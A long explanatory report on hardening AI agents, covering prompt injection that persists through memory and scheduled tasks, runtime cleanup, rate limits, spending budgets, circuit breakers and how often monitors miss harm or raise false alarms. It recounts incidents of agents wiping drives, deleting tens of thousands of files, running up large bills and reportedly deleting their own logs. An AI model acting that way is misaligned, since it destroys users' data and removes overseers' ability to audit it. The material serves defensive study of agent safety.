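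Xu and colleagues also tried three defences on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3-235B. The first told the agents to treat stored notes with caution. The second told them that they could inspect and edit their memory and task list and challenge suspicious entries. The third labelled the stored text as untrusted. All three worked mainly by making the agents less likely to save the attacker's instruction, and did little once it was in the file. On Qwen3-235B, the first defence raised the success rate of attacks through memory from 52.8% to 72.2%.

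The agents that had permission to edit their files did not delete or amend any entries on their own in the five later sessions. They had not been ordered to clean up, though, and a direct order at the end of each task might work better.

The memory results are also an upper bound for normal use, because every test used the same follow-up request, on the same topic as the planted note. Most requests to a real assistant would be unrelated to the note. Scheduled tasks run without any request, so this limitation doesn't apply to them.

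Xu and colleagues repeated the memory attacks with four of the models on another agent framework, Hermes, to see whether the results depended on Nanobot. Successful attacks fell from 52.8% to 27.8% on Qwen3-235B and from 22.2% to 5.6% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with smaller drops on the other two. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to the models, which more often recognised the planted text as untrusted on Hermes. Hermes's scanner for suspicious memory entries and its periodic memory review don't explain the improvement, because the scanner matched none of the 89 files containing attacks and the review never removed an entry. They did not test scheduled tasks on Hermes.

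A second benchmark supports the main finding on a different system. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran 486 cases on an agent similar to OpenClaw in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* After the first session, they discarded the conversation but kept the sandbox, with its files, memory and application data. Across five models, attacks still succeeded 41.9% of the time. False facts carried over most often (73.6%), followed by instructions that changed the agent's actions (35.5%), while planted preferences rarely had an effect (6.8%). Clearing the chat therefore removes only one route by which planted text can reach a later session.

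### Why the runtime should do the cleaning

An agent is a poor choice for deleting what a task leaves behind, even if it follows orders well. A model that has mistaken a planted instruction for its own note has no obvious reason to delete it, and the planted text can also include an order to keep it. The runtime is ordinary software, so it can delete a memory entry without the model judging whether the entry is suspicious.

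The most thorough method is a disposable sandbox. The runtime creates one for each task, keeps the temporary files and cached tool results inside it, and destroys it when the task ends. Nobody has to remember which files the agent created. Anthropic describes a related arrangement for the web version of Claude Code, which works on a copy of the user's code in an isolated virtual machine. A separate program handles the login to GitHub, so the GitHub credentials never enter the sandbox and can't remain there.

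Destroying a sandbox does not affect anything that has already left it, such as a sent email, a log on another server or a copied token. The runtime has to ask the issuing service to revoke tokens, and should include refresh tokens, which a program uses to get new access tokens. Kramer warns that a stolen refresh token may let an attacker keep access after the original access token has expired.

Expiry times are a backstop for when cleanup fails. If the machine crashes halfway through a task, the code that revokes the token may never run, but a one-hour token will still expire. Similarly, if the owner has to renew each scheduled task after a week, a planted task will stop then unless the owner approves it by mistake.

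A cache of tool results can be useful across many tasks, so a company may not want to delete it after each one. The company can instead store each result under its user and task, and return it only when both match. Fahey recommends the same principle for prompt caches. A gateway would send the provider a different identifier for each of its customers, and the provider would keep a separate cache for each identifier.

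The company also has to test that the cleanup works on its own system, especially since CarryoverBench's results differed so much between Nanobot and Hermes. A simple test is to run a session with a fake password and a harmless planted instruction, such as adding a certain word to every reply. After the session ends, a tester searches the disk, logs, memory and task list for both, tries the old credentials, and starts several new sessions to see whether the word appears.

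### Limits that depend on what a session has read

Some permission systems restrict an agent according to what it has already read. Under the Agents Rule of Two, for example, a session that has read untrusted text and has access to sensitive data may not send anything out. Such limits are reliable only if nothing the agent read in earlier sessions can enter the current one unnoticed.

Suppose that on Monday an agent reads public GitHub issues, one of which contains planted text, and saves a note about them in its memory. On Tuesday a new session begins, and the program that tracks what the agent has read starts from zero. The runtime loads the note, the user asks about a private repository, and the agent tries to publish something. The tracker counts only two of the three properties, access to sensitive data and the ability to send data out, so it allows the action. But the session has all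 three, because the note brought in the untrusted text.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap. In its example, an agent stores a confidential financial forecast and retrieves it three days later for a report. The labels that track the forecast's origin disappear when the first session ends, so a tracker that sees only the second session can't connect the report to its source.

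A cached tool result can cause the same error if the tracker counts only fresh reads. Resuming an old session can also cause it, because that reloads the earlier conversation. The runtime can discard the context, memory and caches before it resets the tracker, or it can store the labels with the data and restore them whenever the data is reloaded. Discarding is simpler, because labels must carry over to every summary and copy the agent makes.

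Cai and colleagues' system, NeuroTaint, takes the second approach. On a test of 400 scenarios that they designed, it found 93.5% of the connections between outside sources and sensitive actions, and 92.1% of the connections it reported were correct. But it works from complete logs after the event, so it can't block an action. It also needs the kind of detailed record that a cleanup would delete.

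### When the cleanup deletes too much

Deletion is one of the most dangerous things an agent can do. In late 2025, a Greek photographer who gave his name as Tassos M was using Google's coding tool Antigravity to build a program for rating and sorting photographs. The agent tried to clear the project's cache and wiped his whole D: drive instead, according to The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025). According to the AI Incident Database, the command it used deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The agent had run it on the drive's top-level folder.

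The deletion bypassed the Recycle Bin, and Tassos could not recover the files, though he had copies of most of them on another drive. He had been using Antigravity in Turbo mode, which runs commands without asking, and he accepted part of the blame. Google told The Register that it was investigating. The account comes from Tassos, his screen recordings and the agent's explanation, so the exact cause of the wrong path is uncertain. In July 2026 another user described a similar loss of a C: drive in a post titled *CRITICAL BUG* on Google's developer forum, but nobody has confirmed that report.

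Turning off Turbo mode might have helped, if Tassos had noticed the wrong path in the command before approving it. A more reliable protection is to confine deletion to one folder:

- The runtime creates a scratch folder for each task and puts all temporary files there.
- The cleanup program accepts a task number instead of a path, so neither the model nor a typing error can name a whole drive.
- Before deleting anything, the program works out the folder's real location and refuses if it lies outside the scratch area. It removes links without following them, because a link in the scratch folder could lead to the photo archive.
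- The operating system gives the cleanup program no permission to delete anything elsewhere, in case the check has a bug.

The agent needs the same confinement while it works, because with an unrestricted terminal it could still write its own deletion command. If Antigravity's terminal had been able to reach only the project folder, the mistaken command could have destroyed the project but not the photographs elsewhere on the drive.

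### What to keep, where and for how long

People also want to keep much of what a cleanup would remove. Willison (2025) had 379 MB of Claude Code transcripts, called their deletion after 30 days a "nasty default", and published a setting that postpones it by 274 years. *scan-for-secrets 0.1* (2026) describes a tool he later wrote to check transcripts for known keys before he shares them. Investigators need records too, because after an incident like the one at PocketOS, the logs may be the only way to find out which token the agent used and where it found it.

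An audit record can answer such questions without holding everything the agent read. Khan and K S built a log that records each action, its time and whether it succeeded, but leaves out the text of prompts, commands and files. A filter removes credentials before the program saves anything. For the 45 sessions, the log was 20% of the size of the transcripts and contained no strings that matched the researchers' credential patterns.

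Each entry in this log also includes a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from that entry and the previous hash. If someone changes an old entry, the fingerprints from that point on no longer match, and the program detected a change the researchers made as a test. But an intruder who controls the whole file could recalculate all the fingerprints, so a copy of the latest one should be kept where the agent can't reach it. Because the log leaves out the text, it can show that an agent sent an email after reading a web page, but not which sentence on the page led to it.

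Keeping memory after a task ends saves users from having to repeat themselves. In *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems*, Pedada, Dhavala and Patil (2026) tested a system at Apple that saves the user's task instructions, descriptions of the data's structure, tool settings and output requirements. It discards temporary files, reasoning, tool logs, failed attempts and the raw data.

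In their controlled test, the user gave formatting instructions in one session and left them out of the next. The agent completed all 12 tasks with selective memory and 8 with the full history, which took about twice as much input. Without memory it completed none, because it never received the instructions. On 24 business tasks where the user repeated the instructions, the agent completed 23 with selective memory and 17 with the full history. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the results suggest that an agent can discard most of a session without working any worse.

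Pedada and colleagues did not test whether planted text could get into the saved instructions. This is a concern because a program can't easily distinguish "always format reports this way" from "always copy reports to this address". In their system, users write the task instructions themselves, and changes persist only if a user explicitly saves them. A hospital could also have the runtime record each entry's source and refuse any that came from an email or web page.

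Different records need different homes and lifetimes. The periods below are a reasonable starting point rather than the result of an experiment:

- **Finished work** goes into the project or patient record and follows that system's own rules. In Khan and K S's data, when one session read a file that another had written, the median gap was 8.8 days, so deleting everything at the end of each session would have disrupted later work.
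- **Audit records** go to a separate server where the agent can add entries but not change or delete them. They should last at least a year, or longer if the law requires it, because a planted instruction may come to light months later. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically.
- **Full transcripts** go into encrypted storage that the agent can't read, with secrets removed, for 30 days or less. If someone suspends the agent after an incident, the deletion has to wait until investigators have a copy.
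- **Memory entries** stay in a store that only the runtime can write to, each with its source and an expiry date, perhaps 90 days ahead, after which the owner has to renew it.
- **Temporary files, cached tool results and task credentials** go as soon as the task ends.

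## What do limits on speed, parallel work and spending achieve?

A permission determines whether an agent may do something, but usually not how often. An agent allowed to delete temporary files can delete ten or ten thousand. An employee would probably stop long before ten thousand, but an agent may continue until something outside the model stops it.

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. A financial company's agent was reconciling an accounting ledger when it encountered a corrupted value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record and made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour. The calls cost about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions. There was no attacker, and the agent apparently had permission for every call.

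### Kinds of limit

Rate and concurrency limits can apply to an agent's actions and also to its sub-agents, which are agents that it starts for parts of its work. An owner can combine them with three other controls:

- A step limit ends a run after a fixed number of turns through the loop.
- A spending cap ends it at a fixed sum of money or amount of text processed.
- A lock lets only one agent at a time change a particular file or record.

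Locks stop agents from overwriting each other's changes, which can happen even at low speed. Suppose two agents both read an account balance of 100. One adds 20 and saves 120, then the other subtracts 30 and saves 70. The correct balance is 90. With a lock, the second agent has to wait and then read 120. The lock also needs an expiry time, or an agent that crashes while holding it will block the others.

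A step limit roughly caps spending because the runtime normally resends the whole conversation to the model on every turn. In *TurnCost*, Kumar (2026) analysed 600 runs of coding agents and found that the number of turns explained 84% of the variation in cost (on a logarithmic scale), while the average size of tool outputs explained 4%.

But an agent can also run up a large bill in a few steps. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes an agent that rented five large Amazon servers for a job that a server costing $5–10 a month could have done. The bill reached $6,531 in 24 hours, and Amazon later reduced it to $1,894. A rate limit would probably have allowed the few calls needed to rent the servers, but a spending cap at the cloud provider would have stopped the servers.

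A spending cap also has to stop the spending once it is reached. *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on a software executive whose agent spent $1,000 in one weekend. According to *The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026), the agent's account charged the executive's card another $1,000 whenever the balance reached zero.

### The token bucket

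The token bucket is a common way to enforce a rate limit. Its tokens are only a count, unrelated to credentials or to the units of text that models process. It works as follows:

1. The bucket starts full, with *b* tokens.
2. The limiter adds tokens at a steady rate *r* and discards any that would take the total above *b*.
3. Each action removes one token.
4. If the bucket is empty, the limiter delays or refuses the action until a new token arrives.

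The limiter only has to store the current token count and the time of the last request. When a new request arrives, it multiplies *r* by the time since then, adds the result to the count, caps the total at *b*, and checks that at least one token is left. An agent can work in short bursts of up to *b* actions, but its long-run average rate can't exceed *r*.

The token bucket also limits the damage a faulty agent can do before it is stopped. Suppose a person or a circuit breaker suspends the agent a time *t* after it starts doing harm. The bucket held at most *b* tokens when the harm began, and at most *r* × *t* arrived afterwards. Since every action removes a token, the agent can take at most *b* + *r* × *t* harmful actions. This bound holds however fast the agent works, and the limiter works without identifying which actions are harmful.

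In September 2026, a developer alleged on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, or about 468 a second. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported the claim, which rests on that one user's since-deleted post. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was rebuilding a test environment when it treated links as ordinary folders and followed them into the live files.

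If the developer had limited deletions with a bucket of 10 tokens that refilled at 10 a minute, and had stopped the agent after two minutes, the agent could have deleted at most 10 + 10 × 2 = 30 files. Deleting all 48,218 files at that rate would have taken more than three days.

A limit on deletions has to count them in the operating system or the sandbox, where each one happens. The French site Developpez, in *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, attributes a Claude Code agent's deletions to a cleanup script that the agent had written. Running a script can take a single tool call, so a limiter that counted tool calls might have recorded only one action.

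A strict limit would also hinder legitimate cleanup, since a test environment can contain thousands of files. The developer could exempt a scratch folder from the limit, provided the limiter checks where each link leads.

### When one action is enough

A rate limit caps the number of actions an agent can take, but one action can destroy everything. At PocketOS, a single call deleted the production disk, and a token-bucket rate limiter with even one token left would have allowed it.

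One remedy is to require more tokens for actions that are harder to reverse. The limit then applies to the total weight of the actions instead of their number. If a bucket holds at most 10 tokens and deleting a database requires 100, the agent can't delete one without separate approval, however long it waits.

Such weights could be based on *Revisable by Design* (2026), which sorts actions into those that change nothing, those that another action can undo exactly, those that can only be compensated for at a cost, and those that can't be compensated for at all. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) treats an action as less consequential if undoing it would stay within a set cost even in the worst case. Otherwise, the agent can ask a person first.

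*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) turns the idea into an account that many agents share. Before an action takes effect, a trusted program estimates the loss that would remain after any refund, cancellation or recovery, and reserves that amount from the account. If this would put the account over its limit, the program refuses the action or refers it to a person. The agent can't set the estimate, so a compromised agent can't lower it by describing a final payment as refundable. Parkinson and colleagues' budget instead deducts for the time an agent holds a permission, whether or not the agent does harm with it.

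Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested this in a simulation of 50 purchasing agents, each of which could place orders of up to $50,000. The company would accept a total loss of $250,000, and the program counted 52% of each order's value against that budget. This was a cautious estimate, as the average loss was 25%. A $50,000 order therefore used $26,000, so the budget had room for nine of them. Partway through, a price alert gave every agent a reason to buy at once.

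When each agent had only its own cap and rate limit, losses exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times that limit. With 1,000 agents, losses were 48 times the limit. The shared budget kept losses within the limit in every run, and they averaged about half of it.

The budget let through all routine orders before the alert but only 14% of the orders that the alert prompted. Once the budget ran out, ordinary purchases also had to wait for the next refill. Letting an authority approve a limited number of extra orders restored 93% of those later purchases and added $75,000 of recorded risk.

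The result depends heavily on correct prices. When the program charged half the proper amount, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs. When colluding agents got final transfers labelled as refundable, that share rose to 77%. The simulated agents followed simple probabilities and were not language models, so the result is good evidence about the arithmetic of separate limits but weak evidence about how a real company's agents would behave.

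Mohammadi and Bindschaedler looked for the same clustering in recorded runs of real models. When different runs encountered the same planted instruction, an average of 84% took the same outside action. If copies of a model tend to fail together, limits set on each copy will often allow too much in total.

### Sub-agents and retries

The same problem arises when one agent starts others. If each of *n* agents has its own bucket, together they can take *n* × (*b* + *r* × *t*) actions. *GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna* (2026), a post on a developer's blog, says that OpenAI's Codex command-line program supports six sub-agents at once. With the limits from the deletion example, six sub-agents and their parent could delete 7 × 30 = 210 files in two minutes.

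A concurrency limit doesn't fix this, because a new sub-agent with a full bucket can replace each one that finishes. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) reports that one prompt to a Codex agent led to 826 child tasks and an estimated $78,000 of use, with no spending cap. The story is hard to check, partly because the agent reportedly deleted most of the logs. But overspending of this kind was easy to miss, because the Codex program gave users no total for a parent agent and its sub-agents in July 2026, according to *The 272K Tripwire* (2026), from the same blog.

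All the agents working on a task should draw on one budget. The limiter must check the balance and subtract from it in a single step, or two agents could both find the last token available and use it. A smaller cap on each branch of the work prevents one faulty branch from using the whole budget. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, such a cap let an unaffected branch complete 89% of its work, up from 48%.

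Retries multiply load in a similar way. If an agent tries a failing tool three times, the tool calls a service three times per try, and the service queries a database three times per call, one request becomes 27 queries. In *Intelligent Load Management for LLM Calls*, Kovi (2026) warns that agents often respond to an error by widening the search or trying another tool, which adds load to a system that is already struggling. Kovi, a practitioner, recommends caps on retries and total tool calls, detection of repeated calls, and a concurrency limit for each customer, but provides no measurements.

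If a rate limiter refuses an action by returning an error, the agent may switch to a more powerful tool, as agents often did after temporary errors in ToolPrivBench. Making the agent wait a few seconds for a token avoids giving it an error to work around, though none of the studies discussed here tested this.

### How caps affect task success

Some commercial products already limit how many turns an agent can take. Redpanda's *Understand Agent Concepts*, which documents a platform for running agents, suggests a limit of 10–20 turns for simple queries and 40–100 for complex analysis. An agent that reaches its limit fails without giving a final answer. The platform also runs at most three tool calls in parallel and stops waiting for a sub-agent after 10 minutes.

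In *More with Less*, Gao and Peng (2025) measured the effect of capping an agent's turns on 100 software-repair tasks. They ran three models without a cap, then capped each at the number of turns within which three-quarters of its uncapped runs had ended. In one version, the agent was told on every turn how many turns it had left. In another, it started with a lower cap, set at its median number of turns, and received one extension if it needed more. Each cell shows the share of tasks solved and, where reported, the total cost.

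| Model | No cap | Cap, no reminders | Cap with reminders | Lower cap, one extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75%, $585 | 63% | 71%, $447 | 70%, $387 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63%, $408 | 54% | 65%, $129 | 64%, $98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62%, $322 | 54% | 57%, $198 | 59%, $174 |

The reminders seem to have helped a good deal, but Gao and Peng did not test a cap without reminders. They estimated its results from the uncapped runs by counting any run that went over the cap as a failure, which assumes that an interrupted agent's unfinished work is worthless.

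That assumption matters. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) applied the same cap to recorded runs of a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B. The cap saved 13–21% of the cost but reduced the share of tasks solved by 8–16 percentage points. If the agent submitted its current code when it reached the cap, the saving was the same and the loss was at most 4.3 points. Another rule stopped the agent once its own tests had passed twice on the same code. In a repeat test on new runs, this rule saved 23% of the cost and lost about one point, although the test could not rule out a loss of more than two.

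Tight caps do more harm. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) randomly varied the conditions in small repair tasks with an open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. A cap on text that allowed about two attempts cut the share of tasks solved from 73.5% to 53.5%, and the text processed per solved task about twelvefold. Telling the agent about the cap helped no more than adding an unrelated sentence of similar length, and a running countdown did no better.

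This conflicts with the apparent benefit of Gao and Peng's reminders, possibly because an agent can count its remaining turns more easily than it can estimate how much text it will use. But *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) found that a notice about a text budget helped, reducing the runs stopped at the cap from 10 of 24 to 2 of 16. The effect probably depends on the model and on whether the agent can still change its plan.

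A cap can also stop runs that could have finished with a higher limit. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a limit of 60 turns stopped 112 runs of the model Kimi K3, and 108 of them finished when the researchers reran them with a limit of 120. Beyond some point, though, raising the cap adds little. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a substantially larger text budget gave one model a negligible gain on cybersecurity tasks. An owner can find that point only by measuring how long successful runs of the same kind of task take.

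### Limiting only destructive actions

People often use agents for their speed. Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, ran about 100 copies of Codex at once on the project, and they made 7.6 million requests in 30 days, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. OpenAI, his employer, covered the $1.3 million bill as a research investment. With a limit of ten requests a minute across all the copies, the same work would have taken about 17 months.

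The owner can instead limit only destructive actions and let the agents read code, write drafts and run tests at full speed. If one in a thousand of Steinberger's requests had deleted something outside a scratch folder, there would have been about one such deletion every six minutes. A limit of ten deletions a minute would rarely have delayed the work, but it would have stopped a burst of hundreds a second.

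A limit on deletions would not stop an agent from running up a large bill in a loop of harmless queries, or from copying private records to an outside address. Those risks need separate caps on spending and outgoing data, which the owner can set well above normal use. The experiments on task success capped all turns or all text, so they are a poor guide to how much a limit on deletions alone would reduce task success.

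## When should an agent be suspended automatically?

A rate limit slows a faulty agent but doesn't stop it. An agent limited to ten deletions a minute can still delete about 4,800 files in an eight-hour night if nobody is watching. A circuit breaker suspends the agent without waiting for a person to notice, but it's hard to find a trigger condition that distinguishes harmful sessions from ordinary ones.

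### Circuit breakers in markets and software

Circuit breakers are named after the electrical device that cuts the current when too much flows. US stock exchanges adopted the idea after the crash of October 1987. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. These halts apply regardless of why prices fell, and they give everyone time to find out the cause.

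Software engineers use circuit breakers between a program and a service it depends on. Michael Nygard popularised the pattern in his 2007 book *Release It!*. The breaker has three states:

- Closed: calls pass through, as current does in a closed circuit, and the breaker counts failures.
- Open: after, say, five failures in a row, the breaker refuses every call immediately.
- Half-open: after a wait of perhaps 30 seconds, the breaker lets a few trial calls through. It closes if they succeed and opens again if they fail.

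The same states can describe an agent. A closed breaker lets it work normally, and an open one suspends it. In the half-open state, the agent might read files and propose changes for a person to approve. But a timer alone shouldn't move an agent from open to half-open. An overloaded server often recovers if left alone, but a planted instruction will still be in the agent's context or memory 30 seconds later.

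(Researchers also use the name "circuit breakers" for an unrelated training method that changes a model's internal processing to interrupt harmful output.)

A breaker can also respond in stages. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Distributional AGI Safety* for online markets where many agents trade services. Warning signs include a sudden rise in transactions between agents and one group taking an unusual share of resources. The response starts with higher transaction costs or rate limits for the agents concerned, and can go as far as pausing all non-essential activity in the market. Full operation resumes only after overseers have classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. The paper includes no experiments, but a staged response would also suit a single company, because a weak warning sign can justify slowing an agent but not stopping it completely.

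### What can trigger a suspension

The simplest trigger is a fixed rule against an operation that the task never needs, such as turning off the logs. The owner can also leave a decoy credential, a fake key, in a file that no task requires and suspend any agent that tries to use it. Since nobody has a good reason to use the key, false alarms should be rare. At PocketOS, a decoy might have caught the agent as it searched for a token, but only if the agent had tried the decoy before the real one.

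Fixed rules miss whatever their writers didn't foresee, and broad ones also stop legitimate work. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) demonstrates a related problem. An AI agent and an ordinary program ran the same script and made the same pattern of connections, so a rule based on that behaviour alone has to flag both or neither. Similarly, a rule based only on the deletion command can't separate deletions the user asked for from those the user didn't.

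Suspending an agent after a set number of calls stops loops like that of the accounting agent that made 15,000 paid calls in under an hour. It doesn't prevent a single destructive call, and it also stops long jobs that are going well.

A statistical trigger compares the agent's current behaviour with its past behaviour, so it can catch problems that nobody wrote a rule for. For example, if an agent that normally handles invoices starts reading staff files, the change will stand out. But a legitimate new task also stands out, and if behaviour gets worse slowly, the baseline can shift with it.

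An agent's behaviour also varies between runs of the same task, even when nothing has changed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures how much results, actions, order of steps and cost differ between runs. Operators need to measure this normal variation before a monitor can flag anything as unusual. The wider the variation, the easier it is for harmful behaviour to pass as normal.

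The last option is a second model that reads the user's request and judges whether each action fits it. It can use context that a fixed rule ignores, but it is slower and more expensive, and its mistakes are harder to predict.

### AgentCity's thresholds

Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, combine several of these triggers in a design for governing agents that belong to different owners and work together. A component called the Guardian freezes an agent that does any of the following:

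- produces output more than 2 standard deviations from its usual behaviour
- makes more than 40 tool calls on one task
- sends or receives more than 120 messages on one task.

To measure the first, the Guardian uses an embedding model to convert the agent's output into a list of 3,072 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The Guardian averages the lists from the agent's last 20 tasks and measures how far the new output is from that average. It needs at least five past tasks to start, and two embedding models from different companies must agree before it freezes the agent.

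The published formula seems to be wrong because it divides the distance by the standard deviation without first subtracting the average distance. Suppose an agent's outputs are typically 0.30 from the average, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A typical output would score 0.30/0.05 = 6 and trigger a freeze, whereas the usual calculation gives (0.30 − 0.30)/0.05 = 0.

Even with that corrected, the threshold is strict. If the scores follow a normal distribution, as Ruan and Zhang assume, 2.28% of ordinary outputs will exceed it. Their worked example is an eight-step task. If the Guardian checks each step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − 0.0228)⁸, or about 17%. Requiring two models to agree lowers that chance, but both are given the same text and may flag the same harmless outputs as unusual.

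The limit of 40 tool calls could also cut off runs that would have finished with a higher limit, as the 60-turn limit did in the test of Kimi K3.

Repeated freezes stop the whole mission, meaning all the agents' work on a shared goal. The paper's text sets the threshold at more than three freezes in 20 minutes, but its pseudocode stops the mission at the third freeze for an agent with no reputation and at the sixth for the most trusted. Ruan and Zhang recognise that an attacker could exploit this rule by provoking three harmless-looking anomalies within 19 minutes. One of their remedies doubles the counting period after each emergency stop, to 40 minutes and then 80. This appears to make the attack easier, because freezes spread over a longer period would count towards the same threshold.

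Ruan and Zhang published the design with untested thresholds. Their experiments were still in progress, and they describe all their claims as hypotheses. It is best to adjust the thresholds after measuring an agent's normal work.

### How monitors perform in tests

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) measured how often and how soon monitors detect harm. Its main test used 216 coding sessions, pairing each harmful session with a harmless one on the same task. The monitors saw one step at a time, before it ran, and only the first alarm counted.

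| Monitor | Harmful sessions flagged | Of those, flagged within three steps of the first harmful step | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 23% | 77.8% |
| 23 policy constraints | 24.1% | 8% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 95.4% | 89% | 5.6% |
| Patterns first, judge when uncertain | 75.9% | 40% | 44.4% |

The text patterns score fairly well in the first column, but on average they triggered the alarm five steps before anything harmful happened. Many of their apparent successes were therefore false alarms in sessions that later turned harmful. This is strong evidence against long lists of suspicious patterns, but it applies little to a narrow rule such as a decoy credential, which the test did not include.

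The judge did much better, although it took longer to detect an agent gaining extra permissions than one destroying data. Another model, o4-mini, flagged only 0.9% of harmless sessions but detected fewer of the harmful ones (88%). Language models wrote all the sessions, which were tidier than real logs, and GPT-4.1-mini is now an old model, so performance on real work could be better or worse.

Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model to check actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. A fast filter passes actions that look safe and sends the rest to a slower check that reasons about them. The filter alone wrongly flags about 8.5% of real traffic, according to Claude Almanac's *auto mode*. When Anthropic tested both stages together on 10,000 real internal requests, the false-alarm rate was 0.4%, according to BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?*.

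StepShield's combined monitor also had two stages but did far worse than its judge alone, probably because its text patterns could stop a session by themselves. Anthropic's filter can only clear an action or refer it to the second stage.

Auto mode missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial data leaks and 17% of 52 "over-eager" actions, in which the agent did more than the user wanted. With only 52 examples, the true miss rate for over-eager actions could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

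False-alarm rates also depend heavily on settings and on what the testers count as ordinary work:

- *Parallax* (2026) reports that its monitor blocked none of 50 legitimate developer actions in its default setting and 18 of them in its strictest.
- *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) tested a monitor that halts unsafe plans and found four false stops in 250 harmless runs (1.6%). All four plans contained cautious wording, such as a step to check the user's permission, so the monitor stopped agents for being careful.
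- *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) found that a detector flagged 41.2% of 4,160 ordinary sessions. It flagged every session in which the agent looked something up in its memory before sending a message, which is normal for an assistant. The researchers had previously measured false alarms only on sessions with poisoned memory where the attack had failed.

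### Why a 1% false-alarm rate is too high

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day and one of them is harmful. Its monitor stops 95% of harmful sessions and 1% of harmless ones. On an average day it makes 0.95 correct stops and 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100 false ones. Fewer than one stop in a hundred is correct, even though the monitor classifies about 99% of sessions correctly.

| False-alarm rate | False stops a day | Correct stops a day | Share of stops that are correct |
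|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6% | 560 | 0.95 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.95 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.95 | 49% |

Better detection barely helps, because a monitor that caught every harmful session would still make 100 false stops for each correct one. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% makes about half of the stops correct. At 15 minutes per stop, daily review time falls from about 25 hours to half an hour.

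The 5.6% in the top row is the StepShield judge's false-alarm rate. Felicia and colleagues calculate that 60% of the judge's alarms would be correct, assuming that 8.1% of sessions are harmful. If one session in 10,000 were harmful, about 0.2% of its alarms would be correct.

A company might still accept 100 false stops. If each costs $20 in lost time, preventing one harmful session costs about $2,100, which is cheap compared with losing a production database. But this assumes that people keep taking the alarms seriously. *Detecting Shadow AI* warns that a detector that interrupts every software build will lose its users' trust within a day. After many false alarms, staff may restart a suspended agent without checking what it did.

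Monitoring fewer sessions reduces false stops. If only 500 of the 10,000 sessions have permission to delete live data or send it outside, and the harmful session is one of them, a 1% false-alarm rate produces five false stops a day instead of 100. Least privilege therefore makes a circuit breaker more useful, because fewer sessions can do serious damage.

The company can also block individual actions and suspend the agent only after several blocks. Anthropic's 0.4% is a rate per request, so if a session has 100 checked actions and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block is 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰, or 33%. The chance of three or more is only about 0.8%, though the real figure will be higher because an agent may retry an action that the monitor wrongly blocked. Waiting for the third block is fairly safe because the blocked actions never ran, but it gives the agent time to find a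 harmful action that the monitor misses.

A small test can't establish that a false-alarm rate is low enough. If a monitor raises no false alarms in *n* independent harmless sessions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The Parallax test had no false alarms in 50 actions, so the true rate could still be about 6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 sessions without a false alarm. The company could collect them in three days by having the monitor record what it would have stopped without stopping anything.

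### How to stop an agent safely

A breaker has several ways to respond, and the choice should depend on how strong the evidence is and how much harm the agent could do in the meantime:

- Slowing the agent suits a weak sign, such as an unusually high number of calls.
- Switching it to read-only lets it finish an analysis but not change anything. The runtime also has to block outgoing connections, because an agent can leak data by putting it into a web address that it opens.
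- Revoking its credentials also cuts off scripts and sub-agents that use them, wherever they run. Some services check only a token's signature and expiry date, however, so they will keep accepting a revoked token until it expires.
- Halting the process stops the agent on its own machine, but not a job it has already handed to a cloud service.

If an agent uses a decoy credential or starts deleting live data, the breaker should revoke its credentials and pause the process at the same time. Tomašev and colleagues add that the system must track any work the agent delegates, since stopping one agent may leave its helpers running.

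An abrupt stop can cause damage. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database and deletes each old record after copying it. If the breaker stops it after 6,000 records, neither database is complete. The simplest protection is to have the agent copy everything, have a program check the copy, and only then delete the originals. Within one database, a transaction can make a group of changes take effect together or not at all.

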